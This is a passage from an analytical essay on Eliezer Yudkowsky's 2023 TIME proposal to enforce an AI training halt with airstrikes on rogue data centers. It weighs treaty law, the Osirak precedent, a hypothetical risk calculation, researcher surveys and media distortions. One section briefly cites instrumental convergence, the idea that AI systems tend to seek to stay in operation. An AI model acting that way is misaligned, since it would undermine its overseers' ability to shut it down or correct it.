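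Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes overlook which countries the airstrikes could target. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, debated the article with John Alioto, an AI engineer, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026). Shapira described airstrikes as the punishment for violating a treaty that the world's countries had voted for. Alioto correctly objected that this misstated the proposal, since the target might never have signed the treaty.

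Yudkowsky did not propose using nuclear weapons first, but a hurried reader could easily think that he had. He did not say that the airstrike would be conventional, and a few sentences later he demanded that allied nuclear powers accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, without saying who would fire first. However, "airstrike" ordinarily means an attack with conventional bombs or missiles, and accepting a risk of nuclear war is different from starting one.

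### The clarifications of 30 and 31 March

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter over the next two days, and later copies of the TIME article include his answers as addenda.

On 30 March Yudkowsky responded to the charge that he had called for violence. He wrote that he had learned from George Orwell and Robert Heinlein to acknowledge that politics rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, he argued, and if they try to escape, someone will shoot them. He wrote that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war that kills people outright. Orwell had thought that totalitarian governments hid their killing in vague euphemisms so that they would never have to justify it. Yudkowsky complained that critics were punishing him for stating what force his own policy might require. He invited them to argue instead that the treaty did not justify that force.

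Yudkowsky then distinguished lawful force from violence. He argued that someone who says "I do not endorse the use of violence" does not ordinarily mean that nobody may punch a mugger or that governments should abolish taxes. He gave the example of a city councilor who enforces restrictions on new housing. Yudkowsky thinks such restrictions are wrong and ultimately backed by force, but he also thinks that shooting the councilor would harm society and that the shooter would be misusing language to call the councilor violent. He did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong, and he allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

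One LessWrong reader found this use of words baffling. The reader wrote that someone shot dead by a police officer is no less dead because the officer had authority, and that on Yudkowsky's usage the American bombing of Vietnam would count as nonviolent. This seems right as a point about English, since an airstrike on a building with people in it is violent whoever orders it. But when critics say that a writer "called for violence", they usually suggest that he urged his readers to hurt someone, and Yudkowsky did not. Alioto described the article as a call for violence but not for vigilante justice, which is about as accurate as a short description can be.

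On 31 March Yudkowsky said he had meant that a coalition should destroy a dangerous data center with conventional weapons, even if the country that owned it threatened nuclear retaliation. He reasoned that any nuclear exchange would then begin with the other side. He still thought the taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons made sense, and he saw no reason to abandon it in order to ban large GPU clusters.

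Yudkowsky also thought this was plain from the article to anyone who had not "been lied-to about what it says". That is too hard on his readers. Another LessWrong user, who agreed that he had not endorsed dropping nuclear weapons on data centers, found it "not surprising at all" that people read him that way. Yudkowsky has since said that TIME gave him only one day to write the piece. He maintains that he worded the airstrike sentence carefully, and he did where private attacks are concerned.

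### Countries outside the treaty

The distinction between lawful force and violence helps Yudkowsky most when a law clearly applies to the person or country facing force. It helps him least when that country never joined the treaty, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. According to *Article 34*, a legal commentary on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, this rule rests on the sovereignty and independence of states, though it is not absolute.

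On 31 March, Yudkowsky agreed with critics that most agreements, including those against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would bomb a country outside it. But he argued that the alternative was worse, because a plan that required every country on Earth to join voluntarily could not work, since a single refusal would defeat it.

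Alioto gave the example of France staying out of the treaty and someone building a large data center in Paris. Yudkowsky's article does not exempt allies, protect the people who work in the building, or require the coalition to vote before a member attacks. The data center might even be streaming video games. Shapira partly conceded the point. He said that if only the United States and China agreed on a ban and then bombed everyone who ignored it, that would not be much of an international treaty and could be called excessively violent.

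The UN Security Council can lawfully authorize force against a country outside the treaty if it finds a threat to peace, and its decisions bind all UN members, whatever other treaties they have signed. But Russia, China, France, Britain and the United States can each veto such a decision, and Russia was Yudkowsky's own example of a country that might refuse to join. A coalition that wanted to strike Russia would therefore have to claim self-defense, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The legal case is thus weakest for strikes on countries like Russia, where his argument most depends on the strikes being lawful.

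In 2026 he explained the distinction differently. He wrote that the state's force differs from banditry because people can learn the rules and stay safe by following them, and that such force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". This explanation better fits a country outside the coalition, since North Korea could read the coalition's warning and avoid an attack by not building the data center, without having signed anything. However, a strong country that bombs a weak one after fair warning has also acted predictably, and most people would want to know what gave it the right. A reader of the 2026 essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it. The reader cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I and argued that the Crown was the side breaking the rules.

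### The Osirak precedent

Yudkowsky offered one precedent, Israel's airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, on 7 June 1981. Without that attack, he wrote, Iraq "might well have possessed nuclear weapons" when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

As a legal precedent, Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor counts against Yudkowsky's proposal. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress. All fifteen members voted in favor, including the United States, according to the Council's voting record. The Council also noted that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that international inspectors had found its safeguards in order. Israel was outside the treaty and had bombed a country inside it, which is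 the reverse of what Yudkowsky proposed. The Council thought the attack endangered the whole system of inspections.

Yudkowsky could answer that he cited Osirak to show that states do such things and that the world may be safer for it, whatever the Security Council thinks. But historians dispute the benefit. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a secret weapons program where none had existed. The effect was mixed, because the attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later the country was close to having a nuclear weapon. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute adds that Saddam Hussein responded by committing ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money. On this account, the 1991 Gulf War did more than the airstrike to keep him from getting a nuclear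 weapon.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from International Security, Braut-Hegghammer counted arguably three targeted attacks on nuclear facilities by 2011. They hit a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iraq's Osirak reactor, and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. None of the targets was in a country that already had nuclear weapons. She suggested that an attack may persuade a country with a rudimentary program to give up because rebuilding looks too expensive, but a country that has mastered the technology may rebuild faster and try harder.

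Iran has since become a test of that suggestion, but the result is unclear so far. More than a year after the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged sites (NDTV, *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*). But Iran was keeping inspectors out of most of its sites, and they could not verify what had happened to 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*, further strikes in February 2026 led to a war that has killed at least 8,000 people.

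### Whether threats would drive AI development into hiding

The Iraqi experience also suggests a practical objection. A government that expects a coalition to bomb its data centers has reason to put them underground and to develop advanced AI quickly, since the AI might help it defend itself. Developers working in secret and in a hurry would probably take fewer precautions, so the threat could bring about the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.

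The best reply is that Yudkowsky wanted governments to track the supply of chips, and a country that cannot buy or make enough of them cannot train a large model in secret. In his 2026 essay, he described a draft treaty under which all the expensive chips used for AI would go to a limited number of data centers and run only under international supervision. Under this plan, an airstrike is a last resort against someone who has already got past the controls.

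The reply is fairly strong as long as training takes enormous amounts of hardware, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling on computing power is meant to deal with this, but a lower ceiling also makes smaller sites illegal, and those are easier to hide and harder to identify from abroad. A coalition would have to rely more on its spies over time. British and American intelligence services supplied unreliable information about Iraqi weapons before the invasion of 2003, and a similar mistake about a data center could kill people without stopping any illegal training.

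### Strikes on a nuclear power

On 31 March, Yudkowsky gave the example of Russia building a large data center and promising to answer any attack on it with nuclear weapons. He argued that if the other great powers truly believe the data center might kill everyone, they will bomb it anyway, so they should make this clear well in advance. Otherwise Russia might go ahead, believing they would back down. He thought both world wars had started through a lack of such clarity. He added that the argument holds even if the great powers are wrong about the danger, because Russia needs to predict their behavior.

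This is a good argument for announcing a decision to strike, but it does not show that the decision is good. Critics who think he would be risking nuclear war can agree that secret red lines are worse than public ones and still oppose this one.

They can also doubt that the threat would work. If China became convinced of the danger and told the United States to shut down OpenAI within six months or see its data centers bombed, the United States would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in to one ultimatum invites another. China would then have to either back down, having raised the risk of war for a while and achieved nothing, or attack, which might start a nuclear war without ending American AI research.

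Yudkowsky's scenario differs from this one because his coalition includes most of the great powers. In the 2026 essay he imagines the United States and China together facing North Korea, which has perhaps 50 nuclear bombs. They would try diplomacy first. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate if diplomacy failed and they destroyed the data center with conventional weapons, since it would know that it would lose the resulting war. This reasoning is plausible for North Korea but much less reassuring if the target is Russia, which could destroy the countries attacking it.

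A coalition that frightened could also cut off the offender's supply of chips, impose sanctions and spend vast sums on alignment research. In the article, Yudkowsky named no step between discovering the data center and bombing it, which made the proposal look more reckless than the policy he later described. However, he wrote on 31 March that he did not expect any government to adopt the proposal and that he expected everyone to die.

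### An illustrative calculation

The verdict on the proposal depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, but also on how far enforcement would reduce the danger. A person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable has the nickname p(doom). Taking only extinction and only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, enforcement saves lives in expectation if

(fall in the probability of extinction × 8 billion) > (added probability of nuclear war × deaths in that war).

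Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a policy of bombing rogue data centers adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people. The policy would then cause 0.05 × 5 billion, or 250 million, expected deaths. How many expected deaths it prevents depends on the chance of extinction with and without it.

| Extinction without enforcement | Extinction with enforcement | Expected lives saved | Exceeds the cost of 0.25 billion? |
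|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 3.92 billion | Yes |
| 99% | 97% | 0.16 billion | No |
| 5% | 3% | 0.16 billion | No |
| 5% | 1% | 0.32 billion | Yes |

With these numbers, the policy must lower the chance of extinction by a little more than 3 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone with a p(doom) of 99 percent, which is close to Yudkowsky's view, should accept almost any enforcement that works at all. Someone at 5 percent should accept the policy only if it removes well over half of the danger, and someone at 2 percent should reject it even if it works perfectly. If threats mostly drive AI development into hiding, even a person who is nearly certain of doom should reject the policy, as the second row of the table shows.

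One point in the critics' favor is that the airstrikes should get credit only for what they add to a treaty that relies on inspections, sanctions and control of the chip supply. If such a treaty would already reduce the chance of extinction from 99 percent to 52 percent, and the threat of bombing reduces it to 50, then the threat saves 160 million lives and fails the test, even though the treaty and the threat together pass easily. Yudkowsky would reply that a treaty without force behind it would soon collapse. People can disagree about that whatever they think of AI, because it is a claim about how governments behave.

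The calculation ignores future generations. Extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a war with 3 billion survivors might not, so anyone who counts them will accept a greater risk of war. For people with a high p(doom), the calculation also overstates how many deaths the war would add, since AI would otherwise have killed many of the same people. But it leaves out the cures and other benefits that a halt would delay, the deaths that sanctions would cause, and the chance that a halt would only postpone the catastrophe, all of which count against taking that risk. It treats all deaths alike, though many people think it is worse to kill than to fail to prevent a death. The coalition would be choosing to kill the technicians in a bombed data center, whose deaths would be certain and whose country had not agreed to the halt.

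## The view that it discredited concern about AI risk among researchers

A machine learning researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 or 10 percent, find that alarming, and still think it reckless to bomb data centers. Within days of the TIME article, some people who wanted more work on alignment feared that Yudkowsky had made such researchers harder to win over.

### Forecasts from the first days

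One of them posted a forecast on LessWrong and again on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good and many consider AI a leading danger. The writer didn't believe Yudkowsky's plan would work. "I expect we lose credibility," the writer said, adding that it would become much harder to cooperate with people who cared about alignment but also hoped to do good with AI. The writer thought speeding up alignment research might be more persuasive than calling for long bans.

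Another commenter expected the proposals to get everyone else who worried about AI labeled as Luddites and fearmongers, especially if decades passed without an apocalypse. A third, citing the boy who cried wolf, said that if nothing very bad happened for a few years, people might decide the alarmists had overreacted and ignore the next alarm. This commenter still leaned toward the article's approach. As this commenter saw it, advocates could either stay friendly with the AI companies or get governments to slow the companies down and accept that many developers would be angry. If the alarm worked well enough, developers would have to comply whether they liked it or not, so losing researchers' goodwill wouldn't mean the strategy had failed.

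The best answer to the prediction that the article would discredit concern about AI risk came from a participant who thought this concern was already too widespread for one author to discredit. The participant argued that a bad article might have hurt everybody when there were only a few major news articles on the subject, but that by the spring of 2023 readers could hear about the risk from Geoffrey Hinton, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Elon Musk or the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and were less and less likely to lump them all together. This argument is more convincing about the general public than about researchers. Of the four, only Hinton carried great weight in machine learning, and he was still at Google.

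One LessWrong reader expected the article to be more credible than the pause letter. Many Hacker News users had suspected that the letter was a maneuver by companies losing the race to build AI, but nobody could suspect Yudkowsky of wanting time to catch up, since he asked everyone to stop for good.

### How the article could have put researchers off

Few machine learning researchers have studied the arguments about AI risk in depth. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only about 10 percent of the researchers they surveyed in October 2023 said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. The rest have to rely partly on cues such as who believes the arguments and whether those people seem sensible. If the best-known advocate of a view asks governments to risk nuclear war for it, a busy researcher may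 reasonably conclude that his judgment is poor and discount the warning along with the policy.

This inference affects some researchers much more than others. LeCun had dismissed the danger years earlier, so Yudkowsky had no credibility with him to lose. Aaronson thought that the proposals followed from the premises, and to a reader like him, the call for airstrikes reveals little about Yudkowsky's judgment that the premises hadn't already revealed. The article probably did the most damage among people in between, who vaguely respected the worry but had never examined it before seeing it in its most extreme form.

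The article could also have silenced researchers without changing their minds. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may not say so at a conference if they expect to be asked whether they support airstrikes on data centers. LeCun's pun about a "Yuddite-style" takeoff shows how easily a colleague could make that association. Researchers with mild concerns would be the most affected, because they have the least to gain by speaking and don't hold the view that the label implies.

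A third possibility is that the article alienated researchers by how it described them, rather than by proposing airstrikes. Yudkowsky had written that many researchers believed they were heading for a catastrophe and kept working anyway. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who wrote as a member of the field, found this outrageous. The commenter said that AI developers do not share Yudkowsky's predictions and do their work because they expect it to benefit humanity: "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be."

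A member of MIRI's staff replied that he knew from experience that many people in machine learning thought AI was likely to kill everyone and worked on it anyway. The commenter did not believe him and suspected that MIRI's people had isolated themselves in an echo chamber. Another participant doubted that he had ever met anyone working on advanced AI who put the risk above 50 percent, but he often talked to people at OpenAI and DeepMind who put it between 0.1 and 10 percent. He saw no great moral difference between knowingly taking a 5 percent risk of killing everyone and taking a 50 percent risk.

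That exchange is the closest thing to direct testimony from a researcher whom the article put off, and it only partly supports the view. The commenter was angry with Yudkowsky but gave no sign of ever having shared his concern, so there may have been no concern for the article to discredit. Still, people rarely look for merit in the arguments of someone who has just accused them of risking every life on Earth.

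### An informal test with four friends

Another participant in the forum discussion tried to find out whether the article alienated people by sending it to four friends, described as "very smart/reasonable". None of them worked on AI, lived in the San Francisco Bay Area or belonged to the effective altruism movement. The friends had little reason to be polite about the article, because the participant did not work on AI either and had discussed its risks with only one of them. The participant also showed them the summary of their reactions to avoid misreporting them.

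One friend found it hard to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone, but accepted that experts knew more about it and took the danger seriously. This friend favored slowing AI development drastically until the right safety measures were in place. Another found it intuitive that something very powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was dangerous, and wanted safeguards. But this friend thought the article was overwrought and its argument was missing steps.

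A critic objected to one participant that nobody should show the article to outsiders, because it might turn them against effective altruism. The participant answered that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million and that the article never mentioned effective altruism.

The test is weak evidence about ordinary readers. It is even weaker evidence about researchers, and only partly because it involved so few friends. One friend deferred to experts, which a machine learning researcher, being an expert, has much less reason to do. Another noticed missing links, which was also Aaronson's complaint, and a professional is more likely to notice them and to mind. The article also accused researchers, but none of the four friends, of endangering the world through their work. It could have persuaded most of TIME's readers and repelled most of the people who train models, or the reverse.

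### Three surveys of machine learning authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading machine learning venues. Katja Grace explains in the group's *FAQ* on its methods that she led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey ran from June to August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The next ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, about six months after the TIME article. AI Impacts carried out the latest in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

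All three recent surveys asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The 2024 figures below are as reported by the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

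| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 68% | 70% | 72% |

The 2022 sample came from authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and the later surveys added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This change probably matters little, because in 2023 authors from the original two conferences answered very much like the whole group. For 2024, AI Impacts received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

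Neither question shows a collapse of concern, but the rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 percent until just over half of respondents say 10 or more, and then it doubles. AI Impacts used three versions of the extinction question in 2023. Weighted by the number of people who answered each version, about 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. In 2024 the same share was 51 percent, so a shift of about four percentage points was enough to double the median.

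In another question, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run outcome. The median probability for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent.

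This is the best evidence in the surveys that the article did harm. With 559 answers in the first year and 2,704 in the second, a drop of ten points is too large to blame on chance. However, respondents on average also became slightly less inclined to predict *extremely good* outcomes, whereas one would expect more optimism if Yudkowsky had made doom look silly. Respondents may have moved away from both extremes because a year of using ChatGPT had made advanced AI seem more like an ordinary technology.

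Some of the drop may also be due to a change in who answered. About a quarter of the 2022 participants did not answer this question, compared with under 3 percent in 2023. If people who found the subject silly were more likely to quit the long survey, the 2022 figure would be too high. Grace and colleagues looked for biases of this kind and found none that would change the results much.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks were "due to misunderstandings of AI research", which comes closer to measuring discredit. In 2022, 59 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In 2023, after the article, 55 percent did. The figure should have risen if Yudkowsky had convinced researchers that worried people misunderstood AI research. The fall is too small to mean much, since 671 people answered in 2023 and the margin of error for that year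 alone is about four points. Many respondents may also have been thinking of the general public and not of Yudkowsky or their own colleagues. But the answers suggest that a majority of researchers already thought poorly of other people's fears before the article appeared.

### How much damage the surveys could have missed

No survey asked whether respondents had read the TIME article. The surveys can therefore measure only the combined effect of everything that happened between them:

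observed change = effect of the article + effect of everything else.

Support for safety research rose by 2 points in the surveys between 2022 and 2023, but the data don't rule out that the article reduced it. Hypothetically, the arrival of ChatGPT and the events after it could have raised support by 8 points while the article lowered it by 6. By December 2024, respondents also expected machines that could do every task to arrive about five years sooner than the 2023 group had expected, which could have raised their estimates of the danger whatever they thought of Yudkowsky.

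The surveys are also too coarse to detect a small effect. Only 263 people answered the question about safety research in 2022, and 1,329 in 2023. Even if both groups were perfectly random samples, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. If one researcher in five had read the article and it had turned one in ten of those readers against safety research, support would have fallen by 2 points, too little for the surveys to detect. The surveys do make it unlikely that a large share of the field stopped taking the subject seriously, unless some other event made up for the loss.

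Even with the same wording, the safety question can also mean different things in different years, because it is about priority relative to the current level. If society was doing more safety research in 2024 than in 2022, someone who wanted "more" in both years had raised their demands, and a flat line would hide growing support. AI Impacts also defines such research broadly, as work aimed mainly at minimizing the potential risks of AI systems, so a respondent who thinks Yudkowsky is a crank can still want more of it out of concern about biased hiring software.

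Researchers can take extinction seriously without making it their main concern. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their primary concern. In the December 2024 survey, 83 percent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while well under half said the same about an AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. If the article had led researchers to give extinction risk lower priority without changing how likely they thought it was, the extinction question would not show it.

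Many people did not answer these surveys, which could bias the results. When Grace presented the 2023 results on the forums (*Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, 2024), a reader objected that researchers who were not very concerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. Scientific American ran an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Both have funded much work on the dangers of AI, so a suspicious researcher might have expected an agenda.

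Grace and colleagues had anticipated that people with a strong interest in the subject might be more likely to respond, so their invitations described it only vaguely. They also offered participants $50, after a trial had shown that payment brought in many more responses. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only a small share of respondents had thought extensively about the subject, which is also evidence against enthusiasts being overrepresented.

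The bias affects a comparison over time only if it changed. If unconcerned researchers were always less likely to reply, every survey would exaggerate concern by a similar amount, and the trend could still be right. But the response rate fell from 17 to 10 percent over the three surveys. If the public quarrel over "doomers" had made skeptics tired of the subject, they might have stopped answering, and the backlash would have made the remaining respondents look more worried. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Only a fairly large change in who replied could turn a real decline in concern into the rise that AI Impacts found, but at these response rates nobody can rule it out.

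A median can also hide disagreement. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania, a political commentator, reports that in December 2024 a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and another quarter at 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. If the TIME article frightened some researchers and disgusted others, it could have widened this gap without changing the median. Testing that would require comparing the full distribution of answers from before and after the article, but only 149 people received the main extinction question in 2022.

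In 2023, AI Impacts added a survey question about what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In October 2023, 35 percent chose a slower pace, including 5 percent who chose "much slower". In December 2024, the total was similar, at 34 percent, but the "much slower" group had grown to 9 percent. The question wasn't asked before the article, so the results can't be used to measure the initial damage. They do count against the idea that Yudkowsky had made a drastic slowdown permanently unthinkable among researchers, at least in an anonymous survey.

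### The extinction statement

Researchers risk nothing by answering anonymously, so the publicly signed extinction statement of 30 May 2023 is a better test of whether the article had frightened them into silence. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Krueger all signed it, two months after Yudkowsky proposed the airstrikes.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* names no policy. A signer could favor a ban, a licensing system or just more research, and could oppose everything Yudkowsky wanted. So the signatures show that eminent researchers were still willing to talk about extinction in public, but not that they supported his proposals any more than before.

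The statement's organizers wrote that experts and journalists were increasingly discussing the dangers of AI, but that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones, and they meant the short text to help. The TIME article may have made the subject embarrassing, but the difficulty could equally have predated it, since Yudkowsky himself had complained in the article that researchers were franker in private than in public. The statement's brevity can also be explained without the article. Critics had spent two months criticizing details of the pause letter, such as the six-month length of the pause and the reference to GPT-4, and a statement without details gave them less to criticize.

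More than 350 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk by the day it appeared. The center describes the signers as AI experts and public figures, so the total is not a count of machine learning researchers. Even if they all were, they would equal less than 2 percent of the roughly 21,800 people AI Impacts identified as having published in 2022 at the six venues it covered. By contrast, in AI Impacts' anonymous survey in October 2023, close to half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent probability to extinction or a comparable outcome.

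The gap between those figures could exist because many worried researchers were keeping quiet. It could also exist because the organizers never wrote to most of them, or because they were busy, disliked open letters, or thought a 10 percent risk was real but not comparable to nuclear war. Without a similar statement from before the article, there is no way to tell from the gap whether researchers had become more reluctant to speak. The signatures do refute the strongest version of the view, that the article made everyone with a reputation to protect unwilling to use the word "extinction".

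### What researchers have said since

By 2026 several researchers at the leading companies were describing the risk more bluntly than the 2023 statement had. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who was staying at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent.

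Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, then published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports their estimates in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10 percent, which he called absurdly high.

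The people Palisade interviewed clearly do not feel that Yudkowsky has made AI risk unmentionable, but they are also the people one would least expect the article to have put off the subject. Palisade admits that it recruited through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. A researcher who lost interest in AI risk in April 2023 because of the TIME article would have had no reason to join a safety team or to agree to an interview about extinction.

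In a small poll that reached further beyond the companies, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. The questions differ from those of AI Impacts, so the results can't be treated as a continuation of its surveys, but they don't suggest that the field considers the worry disreputable.

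No prominent machine learning researcher seems to have said publicly that the article changed their mind about the danger or led them to hide their concern. This is weaker evidence against the view than it looks, because people seldom know exactly what put them off an idea, and someone who hides a concern for fear of ridicule won't usually announce it. But by 2026, three and a half years later, a researcher could have admitted either with little risk of ridicule, since many colleagues were saying far more alarming things.

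Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 study of why they disagree about existential risk. His results suggest that much of the dismissal came instead from unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas. The experts fell into two broad camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. AI Impacts similarly found in 2023 that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

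If researchers dismiss the danger mainly because they have never encountered the arguments, an offensive article matters less than the years in which nobody explained them. But dismissing the danger could also be the reason they never encountered the arguments. People are more likely to read about a subject if they already find it worrying, and less likely if they find its best-known advocate ridiculous. A researcher who read about the airstrike proposal, found it ridiculous, and never looked up instrumental convergence would appear in Field's results as merely unfamiliar with the idea.

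## The view that it gave critics a lasting caricature

On this view, the article gave critics of AI risk concerns a slogan, "bomb the data centers", even if it changed nobody's mind. They could use the slogan against anyone who shared Yudkowsky's worry, including people who had never supported his proposals.

He did not write those words. A caricature, in the sense used here, is a short version of a proposal that leaves out conditions the text contains. The airstrike passage has four:

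1. Governments would carry out the strike.
2. They would first have agreed to halt large training runs.
3. The target would be a "rogue" data center, one that a country outside the agreement was building in breach of the halt.
4. The governments should "be willing" to destroy it, so if the threat worked they would not need to.

Some journalists also added things he had not proposed, which is a separate fault and a worse one.

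### The first headlines

The trade press kept more of Yudkowsky's conditions than anyone else. The headline of DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* quoted his words and also mentioned the ban on large GPU clusters. Its readers build and run data centers, so it mattered to them which ones he meant. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* also kept the word "rogue", and its story said the airstrikes would come "if necessary".

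Futurism's headline, which survives in a Lifeboat Foundation repost, was *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI*. It included none of the four conditions. The story quoted the conditional sentence, but in two pieces. Yudkowsky had joined the halves with a semicolon, so the "if" at the beginning governed both. Futurism ended the sentence after the first half, inserted "he advised", and started a new one with "Be willing". The only change to his words was a capital letter, but the airstrike clause was now a separate sentence that anyone could copy without the condition.

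Futurism's story ended by suggesting that Yudkowsky's take "may be worth a listen", so the caricature came partly from people who thought he deserved attention.

The label "machine learning expert" did a different kind of damage. TIME had called Yudkowsky a decision theorist, but a reader of Futurism's headline would have concluded that someone in the field wanted to bomb the data centers that ran his colleagues' models. Gianluca Riccio, writing in Italian on the blog of the comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, also called Yudkowsky a machine learning researcher. He probably worked from Futurism's story, since he named the same three signatories of the pause letter. In his version, an expert in the field believed that bombing data centers was the *only* way to stop AI. Riccio's opening sentence left out international agreements, a ceiling on computing power and the tracking of chips, all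 of which Yudkowsky had listed before bombing.

The most serious error was in VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. According to VICE, Yudkowsky said the world must "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". He had not said this, and he denied it within two days. A few paragraphs later VICE printed the actual passage, including its condition, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistake. VICE also misquoted him on diplomacy. He had written that governments should frame nothing as a conflict between national interests. VICE first quoted this correctly, then changed it to "anything but a conflict of national interests", still in quotation marks.

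VICE's headline is more accurate than its opening. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But that preference sounds insane unless readers know he expected advanced AI to kill everybody, and the headline leaves that out.

In the same story, VICE also raised a good objection to what Yudkowsky actually wrote, which did not depend on these errors. It pointed out that the United States and China were both racing to develop AI, and that either would treat an airstrike on its own soil as the start of a war. The United States had recently shot down a Chinese balloon for drifting over its territory, and was very unlikely to accept the bombing of a data center in San Antonio.

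People close to Yudkowsky's circle also shortened the proposal. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread with the same title as the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter described him as calling for pre-emptive strikes on countries that allowed "the construction of powerful AI", including nuclear powers. The commenter admitted in a footnote that this was an assumption about what he meant. A clarification was then added for people who hadn't read the article, explaining that he wanted such strikes only in certain circumstances. Few people who use the short version are likely to add such a clarification.

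### Later uses

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, cited the airstrikes as a reason to question the motives of some people who worried about AI. In his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he wrote that these people wanted restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to military airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war. He argued that their worry was mistaken because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, it has no evolved drive to kill anyone, and those who feared it had offered no testable hypothesis. He said he would normally avoid questioning motives but felt justified here because the position was so extreme and its holders were already calling for physical violence.

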